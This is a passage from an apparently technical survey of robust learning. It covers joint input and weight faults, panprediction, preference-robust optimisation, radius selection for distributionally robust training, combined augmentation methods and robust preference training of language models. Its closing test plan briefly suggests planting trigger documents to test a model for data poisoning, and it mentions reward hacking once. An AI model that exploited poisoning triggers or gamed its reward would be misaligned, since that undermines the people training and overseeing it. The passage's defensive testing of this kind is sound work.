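In every row, the combined loss of accuracy exceeds the sum of the separate losses. However, these are averages over five runs, and the results varied widely with the pattern of faults. Without pruning, accuracy under faults had a standard deviation of 31 points. The consistent direction is some evidence of a harmful interaction, but the size of the effect in any one row is unreliable. The apparent benefit of 40% pruning could also be chance.

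Results from larger image classifiers are more mixed. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that training against weight changes alone also improves robustness to altered inputs. Its explanation starts from a single layer. An input change $\delta$ adds $W\delta$ to the layer's output and a weight change $V$ adds $Vx$, so protection against one may carry over to the other. That result agrees only partly with *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, where an 18-layer network benefited from small weight changes in training but not from large ones.

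The single-layer explanation leaves out the term $V\delta$, which appears when the input and the weights both change. Joint training can include it by searching for both changes at once. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the computation by finding both changes from gradients at the original weights, instead of changing the input first and then the weights. This is reasonable if the weight changes are small enough that the altered input remains harmful. All these experiments use networks that are small by current standards, so they provide little evidence about joint faults and attacks in a large language model.

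### One forecaster for many losses and groups

The experiments above keep the loss fixed. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025) introduced panprediction, which allows both the loss and the population to vary. It extends omniprediction, which uses one probability forecast for a whole family of losses, to groups that may overlap. A hospital could use the same forecasts in intensive care and in discharge planning, although the two departments treat different patients and weigh errors differently.

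Let $\mathcal G$ be the groups, $\mathcal L$ the losses and $\mathcal H$ the comparator class, and let $P_g$ be the share of the population in group $g$. For yes-or-no labels, a panpredictor $p$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),y)\mid g]\ \le\ \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E\,[\ell(h(x),y)\mid g]+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{P_g}}$$

for every loss $\ell$ in $\mathcal L$ and every group $g$ in $\mathcal G$. As in omniprediction, $k_\ell$ turns a forecast into the best action under $\ell$, but the comparator may now differ between groups as well as between losses. The tolerance is looser for small groups. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ it is 0.01 for the whole population, 0.02 for a group containing a quarter of it, and 0.1 for a group containing 1%.

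The proof relies on step calibration. Full calibration requires the right frequency of positive labels at each forecast value, while step calibration looks at all the cases with a forecast of at most $v$. For all thresholds $v$ and $t$, every comparator $h$ and every group $g$,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb E\big[(y-p(x))\,\mathbf 1\{p(x)\le v,\ h(x)\le t\}\mid g\big]\Big|\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{P_g}}.$$

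The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster uses ten values equally often, and the true frequencies are alternately 5 percentage points above and below the forecasts. The average absolute calibration error is 0.05, but the errors nearly cancel below any threshold, so the step calibration error without the condition on $h$ is only 0.005. A small step calibration error is enough for the warehouse staff, who raise the alarm for every lorry above some threshold, because errors that cancel on each side of the threshold don't affect them. More complicated losses can be built from such thresholds, provided the losses don't fluctuate too much as the prediction changes.

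Balakrishnan and colleagues find the forecaster through a repeated game:

1. An adversary looks for a group, a comparator and a pair of thresholds for which the forecasts are biased.
2. The forecaster adjusts its probabilities to reduce that bias.
3. After many rounds, the algorithm either returns the best single forecaster it has found or picks one of the rounds at random for each forecast.

To reach a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the single forecaster needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ data points and the randomised one needs $1/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring smaller factors. The randomised forecaster's rate is the best possible even for one loss and one group. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether a single forecaster needed more data. Noarov and Roth have since removed the corresponding gap for omniprediction, so the extra data may be unnecessary here too.

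The number of groups has little effect on how much data is needed. With a finite comparator class, the amount grows with $\log(|\mathcal G||\mathcal H|)$, so for 1,000 comparators, going from one group to 1,000 only doubles it. Training a separate model for each of the 1,000 groups would take about 1,000 times as much data as training for one. When there are infinitely many groups or comparators, a limit on their complexity replaces these counts.

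The guarantee covers every mixture of the groups, as it does with minimax regret over named groups, but it does not cover a change within a group or a group that nobody listed. The forecaster may also do badly on a group where every comparator does badly.

The theory does not cover faults in the stored forecaster, although rounding is easy to add. If rounding moves a correct forecast by at most $\eta$, staff choose the wrong action only when the forecast is within $\eta$ of the threshold $1/(1+c)$. The extra expected cost is then at most $(1+c)\,\eta$, or 0.06 per lorry for $c=5$ and $\eta=0.01$. This argument applies to rounding the final probability, but a flipped bit inside the forecaster could change that probability by much more.

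### Uncertain probabilities and preferences

Decision theory has a longer history of combining uncertainty about the data with uncertainty about the loss. Haskell, Fu and Dessouky (2016), in *Ambiguity in risk preferences in robust stochastic optimization*, consider a decision-maker who is unsure of both the probabilities of the outcomes and their own attitude to risk. In the notation of preference-robust optimisation, the aim is

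$$\max_x\ \min_{u\in\mathcal U_0,\ Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \mathbb E_Q\,[u(\text{outcome of }x)],$$

where $\mathcal U_0$ is the set of plausible utility functions.

Adding the second kind of uncertainty can reverse a decision. In the earlier example, the dispatcher preferred a schedule that runs four hours late on 40% of days to one that always runs two hours late, because the first had a worst average loss of 0.4 and the second 0.5. If the first schedule could run four hours late on up to 55% of days, its worst average loss would rise to 0.55, and the robust choice would be the second schedule.

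With finitely many outcomes, the expected utility is $\sum_iq_iu_i$, where $q_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $u_i$ is its utility, so the two uncertainties multiply, as the input and weight errors did. If only $q$ or only $u$ is unknown and linear constraints describe its set, a linear programme finds the worst case. If both are unknown, the worst case is still at a corner of each set, but there can be very many pairs of corners. Haskell and colleagues develop a duality theory for the joint problem, solve it exactly in some special cases and give tractable relaxations for the general case. They apply the model to the newsvendor problem and to choosing an investment portfolio.

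A designer can also combine a worst case for the loss with a sensitivity analysis for the data. In *Statistical Robustness in Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models*, Guo and Xu (2020) take the worst case over utilities and compare the estimate from noisy samples with the one that clean samples would have given. They bound the difference using the Wasserstein distance between the two data sources. The utility must not grow too fast relative to the tails of the data, or a few extreme records can dominate the estimate. This approach doesn't protect against a later shift in the data.

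Much recent work keeps preferences fixed. In *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025) allow decision-makers to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but their uncertainty set is a divergence ball that contains only probabilities. *The Geometry of Worst-Case Distributions* (2026) also varies the distribution while keeping the utility and the weighting fixed, and describes work on uncertain preferences as a separate stream.

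### Which components each result covers

| Result | Data | Realised model | Loss | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | Changes to each input | Changes to each weight | Fixed | A bound on the gap between class scores |
| Wurm | Inputs in a given set | Weights in a given set | Fixed | How hard exact checking is |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Named groups and their mixtures | Fixed | A large family | A bound on regret |
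| Haskell and colleagues | A set of distributions | Fixed | A set of utilities | Duality, exact special cases and relaxations |
| Guo and Xu | Noise in the samples | Fixed | A set of utilities | A bound on the effect of the noise |

The Risk distance of Mémoli and colleagues covers changes in the data, model class and loss together, but it bounds how much the minimum risk can change after retraining. The Lipschitz bound for a fixed model also applies to the realised model, although its constants may be too large to be useful for a deep network.

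The frameworks from 2026 with the broadest aims still concentrate on data. Hanselle and colleagues use three axes: how to build a reference distribution, which distributions to allow around it, and whether to use the worst of these, the best or something in between. They note that relaxing uncertain labels can amount to changing the loss, for example from squared error to the Huber loss, but their framework gives the loss no uncertainty set of its own. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty about the data, changes in the features and ambiguity in the labels, which an earlier theory had combined in a single number. This helps a designer decide whether to collect more varied inputs or better labels.

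In 2026, a designer who faces all three kinds of change can choose between a general bound that is often loose and stronger methods that keep at least one component fixed. For a warehouse model with one slope, the designer can solve the joint problem exactly. With a deep network, the designer can train against changes in the inputs and weights and, if the loss is still unknown, train the network to forecast probabilities so that users can apply their own losses later. The guarantees for the separate parts don't necessarily hold for the combination, since a weight fault can destroy the calibration that the forecasts depend on.

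## Choosing the size of the sets, training and testing the result

The joint objective needs a radius for every set, and a small change in one radius can alter the learned model. In the first warehouse calculation, raising the Wasserstein radius from 0.3 to 0.4 moved the best slope from 2 to 1.5. Designers can choose a radius using statistical theory, their knowledge of the equipment and its users, or validation data held back from training to compare models. Theory gives the most precise radius, but only for the error from having a finite sample.

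### Radii for sampling error

A Wasserstein ball can be made large enough to contain the true distribution $P$, but with many features its radius then shrinks very slowly as the dataset grows. Kuhn and colleagues note that this rate is essentially the best possible.

Blanchet and colleagues describe a weaker requirement, that the ball contain some distribution whose best model is also the best model for $P$. Suppose the task is to guess a single number under squared error, where the best guess is the mean. Let $\mu$ be the true mean and $\bar x$ the sample mean. Shifting every record by $\mu-\bar x$ gives a dataset with mean $\mu$, at a Wasserstein distance of $|\mu-\bar x|$ from the original. No closer distribution has mean $\mu$, because moving the mass by an average distance of $\varepsilon$ changes the mean by at most $\varepsilon$. If the $m$ records have standard deviation $\sigma$,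 a radius of $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt m$ is enough in about 95% of samples. For unloading times with a standard deviation of 1 hour, this radius is about 0.2 hours with 100 records and 0.02 hours with 10,000.

Linear rules benefit similarly because they use the features only through $w\cdot x$, which is one number per record. Kuhn and colleagues cite results that use this to get a radius of order $1/\sqrt m$ in any number of dimensions.

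Divergence balls have a different scale. A chi-squared ball of radius $r$ adds up to $\sqrt r\,\sigma$ to the risk, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the losses, so $r$ has to shrink like $1/m$ for the added risk to shrink like $1/\sqrt m$. For a model with one parameter, the rule that Blanchet and colleagues give leads to $r=3.84/m$ at 95% confidence. The worst-case risk is then

$$\bar L+\sqrt{\frac{3.84}{m}}\,\sigma=\bar L+1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m},$$

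which is the familiar upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the average loss.

Kuhn and colleagues compare the rates at which a Wasserstein radius can shrink. If it shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt m$, sampling noise outweighs its effect and DRO behaves like ERM. If it shrinks more slowly, the shape of the ball largely determines the result. At a rate of exactly $1/\sqrt m$, the radius's effect and the noise are of similar size, and DRO acts as a regulariser.

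Even with a well-chosen radius, the DRO solution varies as much from sample to sample as the ERM solution in large samples, and it also has a bias of order $1/\sqrt m$. Blanchet and colleagues accept that this is a valid criticism if mean squared error is all that matters. The benefit is that, with high probability, the training objective exceeds the average loss on new data. I don't expect this to matter much to someone with plentiful data, a small model and no reason to fear a shift.

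### Radii for a shift

More data does not make a shift smaller. Suppose heavy lorries make up 10% of the records and will make up 20% of next year's deliveries. The chi-squared divergence between the two mixes is 0.11, however many records there are. The statistical radius for $m$ records is $3.84/m$, which falls below 0.11 at about 35 records, so with more data than that the set no longer covers this shift. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore keep the radius fixed as the sample grows. Blanchet and colleagues add that choosing a set for an unknown shift also depends on how much risk the decision-maker will accept, so it is not purely a statistical problem.

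Domain knowledge can supply the number directly. If the manufacturer guarantees the scale to within 0.3 tonnes, each load needs a set of that size. If the designer wants to protect any group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, the radius follows from a short calculation. When such a group becomes the whole population, the weight of its members rises by a factor of $1/\alpha$ and all other weights fall to zero. The chi-squared divergence is

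$$\alpha\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)^2+(1-\alpha)=\frac1\alpha-1,$$

which is 4 for a group of 20% and 9 for a group of 10%. A ball this large also contains many distributions that don't correspond to any such group. Duchi and Namkoong point to a tighter alternative, conditional value at risk, because the average of the largest 10% of losses is exactly the expected loss of the worst group of that size.

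Knowledge can determine the set's shape as well as its size. Blanchet and colleagues describe a portfolio method that uses option prices to estimate how uncertain each past return is as a guide to the future. If the market expects twice the average volatility, the method counts any change to that return as half as large, so the adversary makes more of its changes where investors are least sure. Blanchet and colleagues also describe a method for a designer with a large old dataset and a small new one. It allows only distributions within one radius of the old data and a second radius of the new data. The warehouse could use this method, with the first few deliveries from a new supplier as the new dataset.

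### What validation data can reveal

A random validation sample comes from the same source as the training data, so it can help choose a radius for sampling error but not for a shift. The next table illustrates this with the warehouse records, using absolute error and a Wasserstein ball in which only the loads can change. The last column gives the error when every load is misread by 0.5 tonnes in the most harmful direction.

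| Training radius | Learned slope | Error with correct loads | Error with misread loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.33 to 1.67 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.58 |
| Above 1.67 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The smallest radius looks best when the loads are correct, but its error rises by a full hour in the last column. When the radius is too large, the error is high in both tests and hardly differs between them. At slope 0 the rule predicts zero hours for every lorry, so misreading the load can't increase its error. A small gap between the two tests is therefore not enough to show that the method worked.

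Duchi and Namkoong suggest two ways to build validation data that differ from the training data. One is to sort the records by label into five equal groups, hold back a fifth of each group, and choose the radius with the lowest loss on the worst group. For the warehouse, this would stop a good average from hiding poor forecasts for the slowest deliveries. The other is to tune on a small extra dataset from a population known to be harder than average. In their simulations, both methods did well on the worst group but moderately worse on average. Neither extends the formal guarantee, which still covers only the distributions in the ball.

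Their simulations also show that caution can raise the average loss. In one, they trained linear classifiers on 100 points with 10% of the labels flipped, then rotated the true boundary between the classes. Without rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss. Under large rotations, the order of the methods reversed, and the most cautious version of DRO did best. In a regression test with 2,000 points, one feature had a stronger effect in the 5% of cases where its value was highest. Larger radii reduced the 90th percentile of the loss and slightly raised the average.

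### Several methods in one training procedure

A designer who expects more than one problem with the data has to choose both the methods and their strengths. Hanselle and colleagues combine these choices into a single search. They describe each method using the three axes mentioned earlier: its reference distribution, its ambiguity set and whether it is pessimistic or optimistic.

| Method | Reference distribution | Ambiguity set | Stance |
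|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | The data | The reference alone | None needed |
| Vicinal risk minimisation | The data with noise added to the inputs | The reference alone | None needed |
| Mixup | Blends of two records and their labels | The reference alone | None needed |
| Label smoothing | The data with less certain labels | The reference alone | None needed |
| Label relaxation | The data | Labels that differ by a limited amount | Optimistic |
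| Wasserstein DRO | The data | A Wasserstein ball | Pessimistic |

Their training procedure passes each batch of data through four stages:

1. Enrich the batch with noisy inputs or blended records.
2. Move each input a limited distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Soften the labels, or replace them with the most or least favourable labels within a limit.
4. Combine the losses into one number, giving more weight to high losses (pessimistic) or low ones (optimistic).

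The procedure then updates the model once. A designer can switch off any stage, and switching off all four leaves ERM.

In the pessimistic version of the fourth stage, the combined loss is

$$\tau\log\sum_g p_g\,e^{L_g/\tau},$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in cell $g$ of the batch, $p_g$ is the cell's reference weight, and a smaller $\tau$ means more caution. A cell can be a single record or a named group. The optimistic version reverses the sign of $\tau$. For four equally weighted losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the ordinary average is 4. At $\tau=5$ the pessimistic value is 5.46 and the optimistic value is 3.05. As $\tau$ approaches zero, they approach 10 and 1.

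With named groups, the pessimistic limit is Group DRO, but small batches can leave out some groups. On the Waterbirds photographs, the rarest group was missing from about a fifth of the batches of 128 images. Training on such a batch targets the group with the highest loss in that batch, which may not be the worst group overall. Keeping a running average of each group's loss avoids this problem.

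### When a combination adds nothing

Some combinations only repeat what one of their parts can do alone. Hanselle and colleagues prove this for linear rules with an intercept, trained with squared error. Let $e_i$ be the error on record $i$. When Mixup blends records $i$ and $j$ in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the error on the blend is $\lambda e_i+(1-\lambda)e_j$. Averaged over all pairs and proportions, the squared error is

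$$(1-2c)\,\frac1m\sum_i e_i^2+2c\,\Big(\frac1m\sum_i e_i\Big)^2,$$

where $c$ is the average of $\lambda(1-\lambda)$. The intercept lets ERM bring the average error to zero. The ERM solution therefore minimises both terms, and Mixup returns the same rule as ERM.

Gaussian noise on the inputs penalises the squared weights, as the shifted copies of the warehouse records did. Adding Mixup gives the same solution as noise alone with a penalty $1/(1-2c)$ times as large. If all mixing proportions are equally likely, $c=1/6$ and the factor is 1.5. A designer who tunes the noise therefore gains nothing by adding Mixup, and adding it without retuning the noise makes the penalty stronger than intended.

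Label smoothing and input noise affect the weights differently, so neither can replace the other. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 4, and ERM gives each a weight of 0.2. Noise with variance 1 reduces the weights to 0.10 and 0.16. Smoothing the labels by 20% then multiplies both by 0.8, giving 0.08 and 0.128. No single noise variance could produce both weights without smoothing, because 0.08 requires a variance of 1.5 and 0.128 requires 2.25. Smoothing alone can't produce them because it leaves the two weights equal.

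These results depend on the loss and the model class. Consider a logistic model and data in which 25% of the labels are positive at $x=-1$ and 75% at $x=1$. ERM fits both frequencies exactly. Mixup adds points between them whose average labels lie on a straight line, while the model's probabilities lie on a curve. At $x=0.5$ the line gives 0.625 and the curve gives 0.634. Such differences change the best slope. Mixup can also change the fit under squared error when the rule is not linear in its input. The rule $b+wx^2$ fits the points $(-1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ perfectly, but blending the first and last in equal parts produces an input of 0 with a label of 1, while the middle point has a label of 0 at the same input. A designer who changes the loss or the model class must therefore recheck which methods overlap.

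### Results on corrupted images

Hanselle and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same kinds of photographs with 19 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. They used medium severity and sorted the corruptions into four families. The table gives the error rate (%) when they chose the settings on clean images, on the other three families, or on separate images from the tested family. The last option is a benchmark, since a designer rarely has data from the shift that will occur.

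| Method | Chosen on clean images | Chosen on other corruptions | Chosen on the tested corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| Input noise | 25.0 | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Mixup | 23.0 | 22.1 | 21.8 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 19.5 | 16.7 | 14.2 |
| Reweighting by loss | 26.0 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Label smoothing | 25.8 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Best single method | 24.4 | 16.7 | 14.0 |
| Selected combination | 24.0 | 14.8 | 12.2 |

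The choice of validation data affected the error more than the choice between a single method and a combination. Validating on clean images led to a single method with an error of 24.4%, and allowing combinations reduced this by only 0.4 points. Wasserstein DRO would have reached 19.5%, but its results on clean images gave no reason to select it. Validating on other corruptions led to a combination with an error of 14.8%, compared with 16.7% for the best single method.

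Using corrupted validation images improved the combination most on the noise family, where the error fell from about 45% to 22%, accounting for nearly two-thirds of the total improvement. For weather and digital corruptions the average improvement was about two points, and in one of the three runs clean validation did slightly better. Validating on mild corruptions also helped with severe ones. At the highest severity, combinations chosen on the mildest versions had an error of about 28%, compared with 42% for those chosen on clean images. This is encouraging for designers who can simulate only a weak form of the shift they fear.

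In a separate comparison, with each combination's strengths tuned on clean images, adding more methods stopped helping after three. The best single method had an error of 20.8%, the best pair 17.3%, and the best three (Mixup, Wasserstein DRO and label smoothing) 15.7%. The best four had an error of 15.8%, and all five together had 16.3%.

A method can improve average results and still increase the error on some kinds of images. Wasserstein DRO reduced the error on 15 types of corruption but raised it by 6.2 points on images with altered contrast and by 2.6 points on images with fog. Changing the contrast alters every pixel in a coordinated way, and a Wasserstein ball, which allows small movements in any direction, may describe such changes poorly.

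The search is also slow. Three steps of input perturbation raised the time per pass through the data from 7 to 25 seconds. Stopping weak candidates early would save time, but in a pilot study with a quarter of the labels wrong, the ranking after 20 passes was almost the reverse of the ranking after 180. The same study showed that a badly tuned baseline can exaggerate a gain. Mixup led ERM by 7.2 points after 180 passes, mostly because ERM had trained past its best point by then. The lead was only 1.9 points when validation data determined the length of each run.

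The search keeps the model class and the loss fixed, although Hanselle and colleagues mention that the class could become another setting.

### Preference data and language models

The same researchers also trained reward models on about 30,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF in which people had picked the more helpful answer, then tested them on pairs in which people had picked the less harmful one. ERM was wrong on 49.0% of test pairs, barely better than chance.

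| Settings chosen on | Best single method | Selected combination |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs | 48.0% | 47.4% |
| Harmlessness pairs | 38.6% | 32.1% |

The strong result in the lower row required about 21,000 labelled harmlessness pairs to choose the settings, and a developer who had those pairs could train on them. The result shows that robust settings for this shift exist, but it doesn't show that a developer could find them without data from the target. The test also leaves out part of the problem, because the reward model scores fixed numerical summaries of the text, and the network that produced those summaries had already been trained on HH-RLHF.

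On helpfulness data, no method improved the validation loss at any strength, so this loss could not be used to set a minimum strength. Hanselle and colleagues instead considered only strengths that raised it by at most 5%. That is a sensible way to limit a radius when the shift is unknown, since the designer can at least state how much ordinary performance they would give up.

Other work uses the uncertainty set when training the language model itself, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers without a reward model. Let $t$ be a scaled measure of how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other answer, compared with the original model. The loss is $-\log\sigma(t)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.

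*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) protects against changes in the mix of prompts. Its set is a ball in total variation distance, which limits the share of the probability that may move. Suppose half the prompts have a loss of 0.2, 30% have 0.5 and 20% have 0.9, for an average of 0.43. If a tenth of the probability may move, the worst case moves it from the easiest prompts to the hardest, and the average rises to 0.50. The paper proves that its training algorithm converges for a simple class of models.

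*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats only the preferences as uncertain, not the prompts or answers. It argues that developers can keep refreshing prompts and answers during training, whereas more data is unlikely to resolve disagreement about which answer is better. Suppose annotators prefer an answer with probability 0.9, but the true probability may be up to 0.1 higher or lower. Since $-\log\sigma(-t)=-\log\sigma(t)+t$, the worst case adds $0.1\,|t|$ to the expected loss. The best $t$ falls from 2.20 to 1.39, the value that fits a probability of 0.8. For a recorded probability of 0.6, the best $t$ falls to zero, so training ignores the pair. This makes sense when annotations are noisy, but it also discards weak preferences that are real.

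*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers two scalable algorithms, reports that they work under shifts in preferences, and leaves reward hacking to future work. *TPO* (2026) combines three levels in one set: the groups of people, their prompts and their preferences. It reports results better than or competitive with those of standard DPO and earlier robust versions. "Competitive" suggests the extra levels don't help under every shift.

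In reinforcement learning, the set can cover smaller or larger units than a pair of answers. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) reweights spans of tokens within Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared balls. It compares five training methods on mathematics and coding problems under distribution shift. It reports that its method gives more consistent results and keeps the advantage its non-robust starting point has over DPO. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts by how difficult the model currently finds them and lets an adversary use the average loss in each bin.

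However, putting extra weight on a hard prompt helps only if the model sometimes solves it. The underlying algorithm in that paper compares several answers to the same prompt and rewards those that beat the average. If every answer fails, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing from the prompt, whatever its weight. A developer should therefore check whether the hardest bin contains problems that the model sometimes solves, or mainly problems that are impossible or have wrong answer keys.

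### A test plan for joint changes

None of the experiments above changes the data, the stored model and the loss together. Testing all three requires eight measurements, one for each combination of changes. In the next table, the changes are a scale that reads 0.3 tonnes too low, a controller that stores a slope 0.1 too low, and a loss that weights underestimates three times as heavily as overestimates. Each entry is the average loss on the three correct warehouse records, and the original loss is absolute error.

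| What changes | Slope 2 | Slope 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Data | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Loss | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Data and model | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Data and loss | 2.33 | 1.42 |
| Model and loss | 1.57 | 0.93 |
| All three | 2.52 | 1.60 |

Suppose the warehouse tolerates an average loss of at most 2. Slope 2 passes every test of a single change. Adding up the three separate increases gives a predicted loss of 1.57 when everything changes, which would also pass, but the actual loss is 2.52. Testing the data and loss changes together reveals the problem, because a low reading makes underestimates more common while the new loss penalizes them more heavily. Slope 2.5 passes all eight tests, although it does worse than slope 2 when nothing changes.

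For a larger system, the same plan has these steps:

1. Set the tolerance before testing, and reserve some types of perturbation that played no part in training or tuning. Train the model with several random seeds. If the results differ by more than the tolerance allows, the pipeline has failed before any perturbation.
2. Change only the data. Report each type of shift separately, since one bad type can disappear in an average. A sharp rise in error suggests that the radius is too small or the set has the wrong form. High error with and without the shift suggests that the radius is too large. If poisoning is a threat, plant some documents with a trigger, retrain, and test prompts that contain the trigger.
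3. Change only the stored model, by rounding it as the real device will and by flipping individual bits. Look at the worst runs as well as the mean, because the damage can depend heavily on which weights fail. Stable accuracy is not enough if the system also relies on certificates or calibrated probabilities, so measure those again after each change.
4. Change only the loss, by rescoring the same predictions under every loss in the set. The warning sign is that another candidate model becomes clearly better under a plausible loss. If users will apply their own costs to the model's probabilities, check calibration near the thresholds they will use.
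5. Change two components at a time and compare the result with the sum of the separate effects. An excess larger than the variation between seeds means that the components interact. When testing data and model together, search for harmful inputs on the altered model, because inputs found on the intact one may understate the damage.
6. Change all three. If the loss exceeds the tolerance, return to the pair with the largest excess and enlarge the sets for those two components together, or remove one of the causes, for example by replacing the scale. Then repeat the test with new perturbations, since the old ones have now influenced the design.
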